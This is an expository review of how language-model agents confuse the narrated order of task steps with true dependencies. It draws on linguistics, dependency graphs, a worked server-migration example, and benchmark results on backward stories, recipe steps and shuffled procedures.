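# Narrated Order and True Dependency in Task Planning by Language-Model Agents

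## Narrated order, time order and dependency

The narrated order of a task description is the order in which it mentions the steps. This often matches the order in which someone has to carry them out, but not always. "Email the customers once the new server is live" mentions the email first, although the server must go live first. A shopping list can put bread above milk without implying that anyone must buy the bread first. Human readers work most of this out without noticing. A language-model agent, which is a program that lets a large language model choose actions and then carries them out, has to work it out too, because people give it most of its tasks as text. An agent that mistakes narrated order for dependency will start some steps too early and delay others unnecessarily.

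The concepts for describing this mistake come partly from scheduling, where engineers have long drawn the steps of a project as a network, and partly from linguistics, where researchers study how readers work out the order of events from sentences. The evidence below on how closely narrated order matches the actual order of events concerns human-written text and human readers, and does not measure agents at work.

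### From a written task to actions

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of one such agent, OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The program around the model gathers the instructions into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a request, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

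The prompt contains the user's latest request, descriptions of the available tools, and standing instructions written by the operator, the person or company that sets up the agent. Each item has a role that sets how much weight it should have. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating a written plan, but the model has to supply the plan's contents. The loop as Bolin describes it has no separate component that works out which steps depend on which, so any such judgement comes from the model's reading of the text.

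### Three relations between steps

Narrated order is the order in which a text mentions steps or events. Time order is the order in which they happen. One step depends on another if it cannot properly start until the other has finished. In *MATEO*, a benchmark built from 300 Italian recipes, Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026) describe dependency in terms of preconditions and effects. Step B depends on step A if B requires a condition that A brings about, whether directly or through a step in between. If neither step depends on the other, they are independent and a cook can do them in either order.

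Narrated order can differ from time order. In "The glass broke. John dropped it," an example from Wilson and Sperber's *Pragmatics and time* (1998), the dropping happened first. Time order can also differ from dependency. *TutoAI* (2024), a study of tutorial-making software, uses the example of a cake video in which the cook prepares the dry ingredients and then the wet ones, but could have prepared both at once. Narrated order can differ from dependency too, as in "bake the dough after rolling it out," which mentions baking first although baking needs the rolled dough.

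If step B depends on step A, then A comes first in time whenever someone does the task properly. But A coming first does not imply that B depends on it, because one step can precede another by habit or accident.

Dependency also differs from causation in the everyday sense. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied storytelling in the kind of text used to train language models. For pairs of neighbouring events, annotators marked which event began first, with "simultaneous" and "too hard to tell" among the options. They separately marked whether one event was enough to produce the other, only enabled it, or had no causal link to it. Dependency is closest to enabling. For example, copying a database makes it possible to switch traffic to the copy but does not cause the switch. Across 2.2 million documents, the share of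 event pairs with a time order and the share with a causal link of either strength were only moderately correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.5. Because this figure compares whole documents, it does not give the probability that a particular pair of events with a time order also has a causal link.

Some orders are stipulated, meaning that they bind because the operator requires them, even though the later step could physically go first. For example, a company may require a manager's approval before a release, although the release button works without it. An agent cannot infer this requirement from knowledge of how software or kitchens work. It has to find the requirement in the operator's words, so it cannot ignore the narrated order and reason from preconditions alone.

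### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows each step of a task as a point, with an arrow from each step to every step that directly depends on it. The graph has no loops, since a step that had to wait for its own result could never start. In *TaskLAMA*, Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2023) collected such graphs for 1,612 everyday tasks, such as planning a wedding and installing a light switch. By their definition, any sequence of the steps that puts each step after the ones it depends on is a possible way to do the task. Such a sequence is called a valid order, or a topological order in computer science.

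Most graphs allow several valid orders. *The Proof is in the Pudding* (2022), which describes a program that generates recipes, explains that a graph of this kind is equivalent to a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of items unranked. A standard algorithm published by Kahn in 1962 finds one full sequence that fits the partial order, and the recipe program lists every such sequence. A sequence of sentences ranks every pair, so it imposes more order than the task requires unless the steps form a single chain.

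Narrated order can suggest many dependencies that don't exist. In the test portion of TaskLAMA, answering "no dependency" for every pair of steps would be right 53.8% of the time. People also add false dependencies. When Yuan and colleagues asked annotators to draw the dependencies, some at first produced a linear sequence instead of a graph, and the researchers trained them over three rounds of pilot work to correct this and other mistakes. Roccabruna and colleagues likewise looked for fully linear graphs when they checked their recipe annotations for errors.

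Once each step has a duration, the graph also gives the shortest possible makespan, which is the total time from the start of the first step to the end of the last. In *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*, Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) assume unlimited resources, meaning as many workers and tools as the plan can use. The shortest makespan then equals the total duration of the longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path. In their baking example, the steps cannot all happen at once because the dough must be rolled before it is baked, but doing every step in sequence wastes time. With limited resources, the shortest makespan may be longer, because a single cook may have to do independent steps one at a time.

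### A four-step example

Suppose a company moves its website to a new server. The work has four steps:

- C: copy the data to the new server (60 minutes)
- S: switch traffic to the new server (10 minutes)
- N: notify customers of the time at which the switch took place (5 minutes)
- H: refresh the screenshots on a help page (40 minutes)

The new server is useless without the data, so S depends on C. Nobody can write the notice properly until the switch has happened, so N depends on S. The help page sits on a separate site and its screenshots do not involve the server, so H is independent of the rest. The direct arrows are C→S and S→N. Together they imply that C must precede N, so the graph needs no third arrow.

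Four steps have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A valid order must keep C before S and S before N but can put H anywhere, which leaves four: H, C, S, N; C, H, S, N; C, S, H, N; and C, S, N, H. Done one at a time, the steps take 60 + 10 + 5 + 40 = 115 minutes in any order. If H can run alongside the others, the copy ends at minute 60, the switch at minute 70 and the notice at minute 75. H takes 40 minutes, so it fits within that time with 35 minutes to spare. The critical path is C, S, N, which takes 75 minutes.

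An agent might assume that each step depends on the one mentioned just before it. Suppose the operator writes: "Notify customers of the time of the switch. Before that, switch traffic to the new server, which must already hold a copy of the data. Refresh the help page as well." The narrated order is notify (N), switch (S), copy (C), help page (H), so the agent assumes the dependencies N→S, S→C and C→H. It notifies customers of a switch that has not happened, directs visitors to an empty server, and only then spends an hour copying the data.

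The same operator could have written, "Copy the data, switch traffic, notify customers and refresh the help page." The narrated order is now C, S, N, H, and the agent assumes C→S, S→N and N→H. This plan works, but the help page refresh doesn't start until the other tasks finish at 75 minutes, so the plan takes 115 minutes instead of 75.

Researchers usually score such errors arrow by arrow. Precision is the share of the assumed arrows that are real, and recall is the share of the real arrows that the model found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). (Lin and colleagues use the same measures, but the formulas in their footnote swap the denominators of precision and recall, which doesn't change F1.) An assumed arrow between two steps, neither of which needs the other, is a spurious dependency. A real arrow that the model leaves out or reverses is a missed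 dependency.

| Order of telling | Arrows in the chain | Precision | Recall | F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, S, N, H | C→S, S→N, N→H | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | Works, takes 115 minutes |
| C, H, S, N | C→H, H→S, S→N | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.4 | Works, takes 115 minutes |
| N, S, C, H | N→S, S→C, C→H | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails |

A test whose tasks are all narrated in forward order, as in the top row, therefore barely detects the error. The agent only copies the order of the sentences, yet it finds both real arrows, its plan succeeds, and its F1 score looks respectable. The error shows up only if the test includes a question about H or measures the time.

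The chain in the middle row is scored as missing the arrow from C to S, although its path through H still puts the copy before the switch. F1 also doesn't measure lost time. Adding any one spurious arrow to the two real ones gives a score of 0.8, but the delay depends on the arrow. N→H delays the finish by 40 minutes. C→H delays it by 25, because work on the help page then lasts from minute 60 to minute 100. H→N causes no delay, because the help page is ready long before the notice is due. An agent that can do only one thing at a time needs 115 minutes in any case, so none of these arrows delays it unless an earlier step gets stuck.

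Whether N→H is spurious depends on the operator. If the company has a rule that customers must be notified before anyone changes the help page, the order is stipulated, the correct makespan is 115 minutes, and the agent that starts H at once has broken an instruction. The sentence "copy the data, switch traffic, notify customers and refresh the help page" alone does not show whether such a rule exists.

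### Why narrated order is still good evidence

It is still reasonable to read narrated order as time order. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people treat talk as cooperative and expect one another to follow certain maxims. One of the maxims of Manner, which concern how a speaker puts things, is "Be orderly". For a story, this means telling events in the order they happened. An MIT course handout, *Philosophy of Language*, gives the usual illustration, contrasting "They got married and had a child" with "They had a child and got married". The two sentences are logically equivalent, but most people take them to describe different sequences of events.

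An encyclopedia entry, *Conversational Implicature*, illustrates the inference with a couple who "fell in love and got married". The listener assumes that the speaker is cooperative and therefore presents things in an orderly way, which for events normally means the order in which they occurred. So the speaker must think that the love came before the marriage, and must know that the listener can work this out. Grice framed his maxims around the exchange of information and conceded that the scheme needed widening to cover other purposes, such as directing what other people do. Task descriptions serve that purpose, so applying the expectation of order to them goes a step beyond what he set out, though it is a natural step.

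Readers who inferred nothing from sequence would also misunderstand instructions. Wilson and Sperber give the example "If someone leaves a manhole uncovered and you break your leg, sue." The sentence doesn't contain "then" or "because", but the advice plainly applies only if the uncovered manhole caused the injury. They conclude that this unstated link is part of what the speaker said, whereas Grice had treated it as something the speaker only implied.

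The assumption that events happened in the order they are told is more reliable for some kinds of text than others. In *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives*, Yao and Huang (2018) picked out 287,000 narrative paragraphs, because stories often follow chronological order, and used the order of the text as a stand-in for the order of events. The knowledge they extracted improved a system that classifies time relations, so text order is a useful guide to time order in narratives. It is less reliable in news. *Conditional Generation of Temporally-ordered Event Sequences* (2020) cites human annotations of collections such as TimeBank, a set of news texts, in which many events mentioned earlier in the text happen later in time.

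People evidently share a strong sense of how a simple story should run, but that order does not always match the order of events. For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) paid people to write five-sentence stories about everyday life, shuffled the sentences and asked other people to restore the order. For 50 stories by their most reliable writers, 95.2% of 250 attempts were perfect, although those stories rarely contained words such as "first" or "then". For 50 stories drawn at random, the figure was 82.4%. But when experts annotated the time relations in 20 of the stories, sentence order matched time order only 55% of the time. Twenty stories is a small sample, and not all the mismatches were reversals, since 10% of the annotated links joined simultaneous events. Part of what the participants restored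 was convention, such as introducing the characters at the start, which does not show when events happened.

All of these studies concern time order, and inferring dependency from it takes a further step. Narrated order is much better evidence of a dependency's direction than of its existence. For example, the forward telling of the server move puts six pairs of steps in order. Three of those pairs are dependent, counting C and N, and the telling gives the right direction for all three. It also suggests a dependency in each of the other three pairs, which are independent.

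### When to set the default aside

Wilson and Sperber list four ways two events can relate in ordinary speech when the speaker does not state their order. The event mentioned first may have happened first, or it may have happened second, as with the broken glass. The two may have happened at the same time, as in "The home crowd cheered and the away crowd booed". Or the speaker may intend no order, as when someone reports having signed a contract and had tea with a friend on the same day. Independent steps in a to-do list likewise have no intended order.

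Readers infer much of the order of narrated events from world knowledge. Lascarides and Oberlander (1993), in *Temporal Coherence and Defeasible Knowledge*, compare "Max stood up. John greeted him." with "Max fell. John pushed him." The grammar is the same, but readers take the greeting to follow the standing and the push to precede the fall, because they know that pushes make people fall. More context can reverse the second reading. If Max has already felt a sharp blow at the edge of a cliff, and rolls over the edge after the push, readers take the fall to come first. Lascarides and Oberlander model this with a defeasible logic, in which a conclusion that follows from some facts may no longer follow when others are added.

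Linguists disagree about whether the default is a rule. In 1986, the semanticist David Dowty proposed that each sentence of a narrative refers to a time just after that of the previous sentence, unless a time expression fixes it otherwise. He later questioned whether this was a principle or only a description of what usually results from other knowledge. Wilson and Sperber argue that a separate rule about sequence is unnecessary, because listeners already need to know that a dropped glass breaks at once and a planted acorn takes a while to grow, and from that they can tell which event came first. Blakemore and Carston (2005), in *The pragmatics of sentential coordination with and*, add cases such as "She did her BA in London and she did her A-levels in Leeds", where anyone familiar with British schooling puts the A-levels first. The dispute matters less for an agent than it might seem, since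 on either account knowledge about the steps must be able to override the order of the sentences.

Wording also helps. Lascarides and Oberlander note that texts rarely depart from chronological order without a grammatical sign of it. Writers who tell things backwards generally add a "because" or a "had". The backward version of the server task uses "before that" and "already", and a reader who missed both could still work out that an empty server cannot take traffic. The forward version contains no marker, and refreshing the help page (H) last conflicts with nothing the reader knows about servers or web pages. To drop the default there, the reader has to work out that H does not depend on any of the other three steps.

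## Direct tests with backward stories and independent recipe steps

A model that mistakes narrated order for dependency should make two kinds of error. It should reverse cause and effect when a text mentions the effect first, and it should report dependencies that don't exist when a text lists independent steps one after another. Researchers have tested for the first error mainly with stories told backwards and for the second mainly with recipes. In both cases they asked a model questions and did not have an agent carry out any steps. The main experiments date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Later tests address some of the same questions with different materials.

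### Stories told backwards

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) set the causal order of events before generating each story. A language model generated a pool of distinct events, and the researchers drew a few at random and linked them into a chain in which each event causes the next. The model then turned the chain into a story, with one sentence per link. The researchers told it to make clear in each sentence that the effect would not have happened without the cause, so "cause" here is close to dependency in a task. In a forward story, every sentence mentions the cause before the effect, and the sentences follow the chain from start to end. In a backward story, every sentence mentions the effect first, and the sentences follow the chain from end to start.

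In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The backward story begins with the fundraiser, attributes it to the wine tasting, and continues: "The wine tasting was organized as a result of the art exhibition". Connecting phrases like "as a result of" make the causal direction explicit. As a check, some of the authors, who had not seen the chains, tried to reconstruct them from 100 randomly chosen stories and got 98 right.

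The full set contained about 2,500 stories. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B by asking whether one event in a story had caused another, directly or indirectly. They used five kinds of prompt:

- Plain question: the model receives the story and the question.
- Step by step: the model reasons in writing before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.
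- With examples: the prompt also contains short stories with questions and correct answers.
- Graph only: the model writes out the whole causal chain, and the researchers take the answer from that chain without asking the model again.
- Story and graph: the model receives the story together with the chain it extracted, and then answers.

With the first three prompts, GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and clearly worse on backward ones. Yamin and colleagues tested chains of 4, 8, 12 and more events, and accuracy on backward stories tended to fall as the chain grew. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the three worked examples brought a significant improvement, although one of the examples was a backward story about rain, plants and oxygen.

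A tendency to answer yes cannot easily explain this gap, because the researchers drew questions from the chains in the same way for both kinds of story. The gap must come from the order of telling or from the wording that a backward telling needs, such as "because of" and "as a result of". Yamin and colleagues report that the model often treated the event mentioned earlier as the cause. This fits the position heuristic that Joshi and colleagues studied in fine-tuning experiments the same year, in which a model infers that X causes Y because X is mentioned first.

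However, the stories mostly test the direction of dependencies. In a chain, every event depends on all the events before it, so a model could assume that every pair is dependent without losing accuracy. Yamin and colleagues also built graphs with branches. In one, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. Accuracy on such stories was only somewhat lower than on simple chains, but Yamin and colleagues report it for the stories as a whole, not separately for independent pairs such as the outage and the flooding.

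They repeated the test with causal claims from CauseNet, a database of such claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. One chain runs from fatigue to accidents to injury. GPT-4o either wrote the sentences itself or helped select real ones that followed on from each other. Accuracy was again lower for backward stories and declined substantially in longer chains. But the real sentences do not always make a good story. A backward story about bankruptcy, bad credit, rejection and anger opens with a long description of a "serial bully" and continues with what reads like a loan advertisement. The human check covered only the synthetic stories, so it is less certain that a careful reader would have done well on the ones made from real sentences.

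### Taking the answer from an extracted graph

When the researchers took the answers directly from the chain the model had extracted, accuracy on the synthetic backward stories was as high as on forward ones, so the model could recover the right order from a backward story. But when the model received the same chain alongside the story and had to answer the question itself, the gain disappeared completely. The prompt included an explanation that each item in the chain was a cause of every item after it, so the model only had to check which of the two events came first in the list.

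Yamin and colleagues suggest that writing out the full chain forces the model to work through the text, and that the model falls back on the shortcut once it is given the story again. They did not test this conjecture separately. Still, including a correct dependency graph in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will use it.

The CauseNet prompt also made the extraction task easier. It listed the events in random order, so the list did not repeat the story's misleading order. It required the model to arrange all the events into a single chain, so the model did not have to decide whether two events were connected. Real tasks often have branches, and on CauseNet stories with branching graphs, extracting the graph brought no significant improvement.

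### Remembered knowledge as a separate shortcut

A model can also ignore the story and answer from what it learned in training. Yamin and colleagues tested this separately, using only forward stories so that the order of telling supported the right answer. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to increased happiness, which leads to improved cognitive function. A model that relies on general knowledge will say the job did not lead to happiness, but in the story it did.

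About 5% of the relations in CauseNet, such as a path from streambank erosion to higher prices, contradicted what the model judged typical. The researchers collected 100 stories with such relations and 100 without. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

| Sentences | Relation | Plain question | Step by step | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Fits general knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
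| Written by the model | Contradicts it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From real texts | Fits general knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| From real texts | Contradicts it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the contradicting relations, the right answer was yes and the story mentioned the cause first. A model that followed only narrated order would have answered yes every time. GPT-4o answered no for almost half of these relations in the real texts, so general knowledge often outweighed narrated order.

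This affects how far the backward-story result applies to everyday tasks. General knowledge is little help with the random events joined in the synthetic stories, so the effect of order probably looks larger than it would for familiar steps. However, general knowledge doesn't help when the order is stipulated.

### Backward narration in newer models

The closest later test of backward stories concerns time order rather than causes. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 passages, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, and listed the events in each. A model had to fill in a table of the relations between every pair of events, using 13 options such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". About 24% of the pairs with a clear before-and-after relation appeared in reverse order in the passage. The models included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,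 GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The full run cost less than nine dollars, so these are inexpensive models and not the strongest of 2026.

Every model scored lower on pairs narrated backwards. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 41.5%, and GPT-6-Luna's from 43.6% to 28.2%. These figures count missing answers as errors, and many answers were missing because the models wrote table rows with the wrong number of entries.

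The more informative comparison covers only the pairs that a model answered and separates the order of the passage from the order of the event list. The two orders agreed for 93.3% of pairs. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of pairs when at least one of the two orders matched the true one. When both put the later event first, its accuracy dropped to 73.9%. GPT-6-Luna followed the same pattern, dropping to 71.1%. Gemini's accuracy was 37.5% or lower whenever the event list put the later event first, regardless of the order of the passage.

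The two strongest models in the test therefore handled the task when only the passage was backward, and still got most pairs right when the list was backward too. This may help explain why graph extraction worked so well for Yamin and colleagues on CauseNet, where the prompt listed the events in random order. It also suggests that a numbered to-do list that repeats a message's misleading order could do more harm than the message alone, although the study did not test task descriptions.

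About three quarters of the wrong answers that DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini gave on backward pairs followed the order of narration, compared with 47% for Qwen3.7-Flash. Even the higher figure is limited evidence that the models relied on narrated order, because a model that guesses the most common label when unsure would make many of the same errors. That label was "before", which was correct for 60.7% of all pairs.

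### Active and passive questions

Another way to vary order is to keep the facts fixed and reword the question. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, started from 276 cause-and-effect pairs that experts had found in online arguments about climate change. Nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, generated the steps in between, such as excessive rainfall as a step between climate change and flooding. The models then judged each link in an active version, with the cause first ("Does excessive rainfall cause flooding?"), and a passive version, with the effect first ("Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?"). A model should give the same answer to both because they have the same meaning.

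The models' answers to the active and passive versions scored between 0.09 and 0.24 on two measures of disagreement, where 0 means identical answers. When Allein and colleagues reversed the pairs and asked, for example, whether flooding causes excessive rainfall, disagreement rose to between 0.25 and 0.51. They conclude that the models are susceptible to position heuristics.

The results better fit a weaker conclusion, that word order seems to have mattered mainly where the model was unsure. A model that always took the first-mentioned event as the cause would answer yes to "Does excessive rainfall cause flooding?" and no to "Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?" It would contradict itself as much on forward pairs as on reversed ones, but disagreement on forward pairs was low.

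The correct answers for the reversed pairs were uncertain because the models judged each pair without context, and some causes in climate science run both ways. For example, pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees can lead to soil erosion that pollutes water. The two measures also show only how often the answers differed, not whether the model favoured the event mentioned first. Each model answered each version once, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

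### Recipe steps that do not depend on each other

Spurious dependencies need a different test, one that includes pairs of steps that can be done in either order. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,840 yes-or-no questions about pairs of steps from 57 recipes with known dependency graphs. Half of the pairs are dependent and half are independent. Each pair has two questions with the same meaning, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" and "Must Step 10 happen after Step 8?"

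The models did little better than chance when they gave only an answer. Lal and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for dependent and independent pairs, and random guessing would score 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 0.60 (the abstract says 0.59). GPT-4o, which was newer than most of the others, scored 0.49. When the models also had to explain their answers, the best score rose to 0.73, achieved by Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, came out just before publication and scored 0.80.

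The models lean strongly towards answering "dependent", but the averages do not show this. The rates in the table, calculated from the published recall figures, show how often some of the models reported a dependency.

| Model and prompt | Dependent pairs called dependent | Independent pairs called dependent | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer only | 50% | 31% | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 76% | 54% | 0.60 |
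| GPT-4o, answer only | 92% | 81% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, answer then explanation | 86% | 43% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer then explanation | 97% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer then explanation | 93% | 46% | 0.73 |

When it gave only an answer, GPT-4o found nearly all the real dependencies but also reported a dependency in four out of five independent pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro missed many real dependencies but reported fewer false ones.

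The models also gave inconsistent answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only an answer, it answered the "before" and "after" versions of a question differently in 55% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in only 20%, partly because it answered yes to almost every question.

Lal and colleagues also examined 50 explanations GPT-4o gave for its wrong answers and attributed 40% of the errors to a failure to follow a dependency through an intermediate step. For example, GPT-4o did not connect mixing the flour with cooling the shortcakes, although mixing leads to baking, which leads to cooling. Most of the errors they describe are missed dependencies, which is odd because the scores imply that about three quarters of GPT-4o's errors under this prompt were spurious dependencies. The sample of 50 may not represent the errors as a whole.

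### Following the order or just saying yes

Lal and colleagues suggest that the models used the order of the steps as a heuristic, treating an earlier step as a requirement for a later one. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to answer yes. The main questions cannot distinguish between these explanations because they all follow the recipe's order. If Step 7 is listed before Step 12, the question is whether 7 must come before 12 or whether 12 must come after 7. A model that relies on the listed order would answer yes to both, as would a model that always answers yes. Either strategy would score an average F1 of 0.33.

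Reversing the question would distinguish a model that follows the narrated order from one that habitually agrees. Asked "Must Step 12 happen before Step 7?", the first would answer no and the second would answer yes.

Lal and colleagues swapped two independent steps in the recipe and asked the same question about the same step numbers. The answer should still be no. GPT-4o gave the same answer in only 48% of cases, and Llama 3 8B in 84%. This test can't distinguish a model that strictly follows the listed order from one that always says yes. The question still ran in the direction of the list, so both would answer yes each time and score 100% for consistency. GPT-4o's changed answers show that it did neither consistently, and that it responded in some way to which step came first.

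Some of the changed answers may have been correct. In the paper's illustration, Step 7 is "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" and Step 12 is to beat cream until it begins to thicken. Lal and colleagues treat these steps as independent because they assume the sugar goes into the dough. But stiff peaks form in whipped cream, not dough, so the sugar almost certainly goes into the thickened cream. After the swap, Step 12 must happen after Step 7, and a model that changed its answer from no to yes would be right both times. One example does not show how common such mislabelled pairs are.

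The yes-saying account gets some support from what happened when GPT-4o was asked to explain its answers. Its rate of spurious dependencies fell from 81% to 43%, even though it wrote each answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have informed the answer. In the paper's examples, questions that ask for an explanation begin "Explain why or why not", which offers "no" as an equal option. But this cannot fully account for the results, because the rate was still about 68% when GPT-4o gave its explanation before its answer.

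The recipe benchmark MATEO comes closer to separating the explanations. Roccabruna and colleagues showed models two steps, A and B, and asked three questions: whether A must come before B, whether A must come after B, and whether the two can happen in parallel. They counted the model as judging a pair independent only if it answered yes to the last question and no to the other two. They also showed every pair in both orders. A model that says yes to everything fails all the questions, and one that follows the order shown fails when the order is reversed.

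The models included GPT-5.1, which the researchers ran on a fifth of the test pairs to save money. Given the steps as pictures and text, without further guidance, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.80 for dependent pairs in their natural order and 0.39 for independent pairs. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.60 and 0.21. Both models could evidently answer no to some questions, so answering yes to everything does not explain their low scores for independent pairs. Those scores rose to 0.79 for both models once the prompt explained what "before", "after" and "independent" meant, so much of the apparent bias came from how the models interpreted the questions.

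Reversing the order had a more lasting effect. When Qwen reasoned step by step, its score for dependent pairs fell from 0.79 in the natural order to 0.42 in reverse. GPT-5.1's score fell much less, from 0.78 to 0.69. Only the positions of the steps had changed, so this is the clearest sign of order-following in the recipe tests. However, a model might find "after" questions harder for other reasons, and it saw only two steps of the recipe at a time.

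GPT-5.1 answered correctly in both orders for at most 74% of pairs. When given only the text of the steps, as most agents are, it did so for at most 62%.

### Putting shuffled steps in order

The strongest evidence that models don't generally copy the order they are shown comes from tests in which that order is meaningless. In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 how-to procedures from the website wikiHow and asked models for the correct order. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, reproduced the complete reference order for 63.0% of the procedures, including 86.8% of those with two steps and 33.1% of those with nine or more. Nine steps have 362,880 possible orders, so guessing or copying the shuffled order would almost never succeed.

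The failures are harder to interpret. Rahmani and colleagues note that a different order need not be wrong when some steps can change places, but their scoring accepts only one order. A longer procedure is likely to contain more such steps. The reference order is also not entirely reliable, since GPT-4.1 removed some steps and rearranged others during data preparation, and human reviewers approved 81.5% of a sample of the results. The scores measure only distance from the reference order, so they do not show whether the wrong answers stayed close to the shuffled list.

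In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to determine the order in which people do the tasks that make up an occupation. To check whether they could trust the result, they gave the same model shuffled lists of business steps whose order was already known.

Their first set of lists, covering 345 processes with 1,917 steps, came from a catalogue in which practitioners document business processes. The researchers compared orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. The model's order had an average τ of 0.53 with the documented order and matched it exactly for 24% of the processes. Its τ with the shuffled list was only 0.11.

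The other set came from computer logs of what organisations had done, such as collecting traffic fines, treating sepsis in a hospital and reimbursing travel costs. The eight logs covered 215,715 cases. GPT-5-mini put 78.8% of the pairs of activities in the order the logs showed, compared with 50% for guessing. Its agreement with the shuffled list was 0.007, so it did not measurably copy that list.

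For pairs of steps that nearly always occurred in the same order, accuracy was 96% in the traffic fines log and 95% in the sepsis care log, but 49% in the domestic travel claims log. Many of the errors came from unclear labels rather than the steps' position in the list. In the travel log, GPT-5-mini put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, when it meant the finance system requesting the transfer near the end.

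The agreement of 0.11 for the documented processes is small, but probably not zero. Demirer and colleagues report that the average agreement of 0.53 is 22.6 standard deviations above chance, so one standard deviation is about 0.023. An agreement of 0.11 is then more than four standard deviations above zero, if the shuffles were independent of one another. The model may have kept the order it was given where nothing in the steps favored another. This does no harm for a process such as "Analyze deal options", whose four steps are to evaluate acquisitions, mergers, de-mergers and divestitures, because these are alternatives that can be evaluated in any order.

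These results rule out the strong claim that language models simply take the order on the page for the true order. A fairly small model from 2025 can put many steps in a sensible sequence from general knowledge. The results do not rule out the weaker claim that narrated order misleads models in ordinary instructions, because a request to sort a list is also a warning that its order may be wrong, and operators don't usually give such a warning. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (Anika and Miah, 2025) used a similar recipe test, with a prompt that described the steps as "randomly shuffled".

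The logs also record time order, which does not always reflect dependency. For example, a travel claim is approved before it is paid because the organisation requires that order.

Sorting also cannot reveal spurious dependencies, because the answer has to be a complete sequence. Given the four steps of the server move in random order, a model might return "copy the data, switch traffic, notify customers, refresh the help page". This order is valid and would earn full marks, but it does not show whether the model treats the first three steps as prerequisites for refreshing the help page.

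## Text order that makes a task harder without being mistaken for dependency

Language models often do worse when a text presents information out of order. The order may make the task harder, because the model has to look back and forth for what it needs next and sometimes loses its place. Or the model may misread the task by assuming that the narrated order shows which steps depend on which. Many studies report a drop in accuracy that could come from either problem.

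The difference matters to anyone who relies on an agent, because a model that finds a text hard may do better with more time to reason, while one that misreads it can carry out the wrong plan without any sign of trouble. The experiments below use logic puzzles, arithmetic, small programs and quiz questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents that take actions.

### The errors each explanation predicts

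Suppose an operator describes the server move backwards, mentioning the notice first, then the switch, then the copy. If this order only makes the text harder for a model to follow, its mistakes should vary between attempts. It might leave out the copy on one attempt and declare the task impossible on the next. A model that mistakes the narrated order for the required one should make the same error each time, following that order and sending the notice first.

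The explanations also differ on which order should be worst. A model that mistakes text order for dependency should do worst on exact reversal, which puts every pair of steps in a chain the wrong way round, while a random shuffle leaves about half the pairs right. A model that struggles to find the next step should do worst on a random shuffle, because in a reversed text the next step is always just above the current one, and a reader can also start from the goal and work back.

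A model that has lost track of where it is in the task may follow the order of the text without treating it as a dependency, so errors that match the narrated order do not prove that the model misread the text.

### Logical rules out of order

The best-known study of this kind, *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024), is now of historical interest because it tested models from 2023 and early 2024. It gave models a list of facts and a list of rules with nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz". The model had to prove a conclusion step by step, and its answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and some problems also contained 5 or 10 irrelevant rules.

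The researchers presented every problem with its rules in five orders, from the order in which the proof uses them (a Kendall's τ of 1) to the reverse (−1). All four models did best with the proof's order. With other orders, accuracy fell by up to 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L, and by more than 40 for GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The types of error are more informative than the size of the drop. The table gives percentages of 200 problems for the two stronger models, on proofs that needed 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules. "Gave up" means the model wrongly said the conclusion could not be proved. In the remaining errors, the model invented rules.

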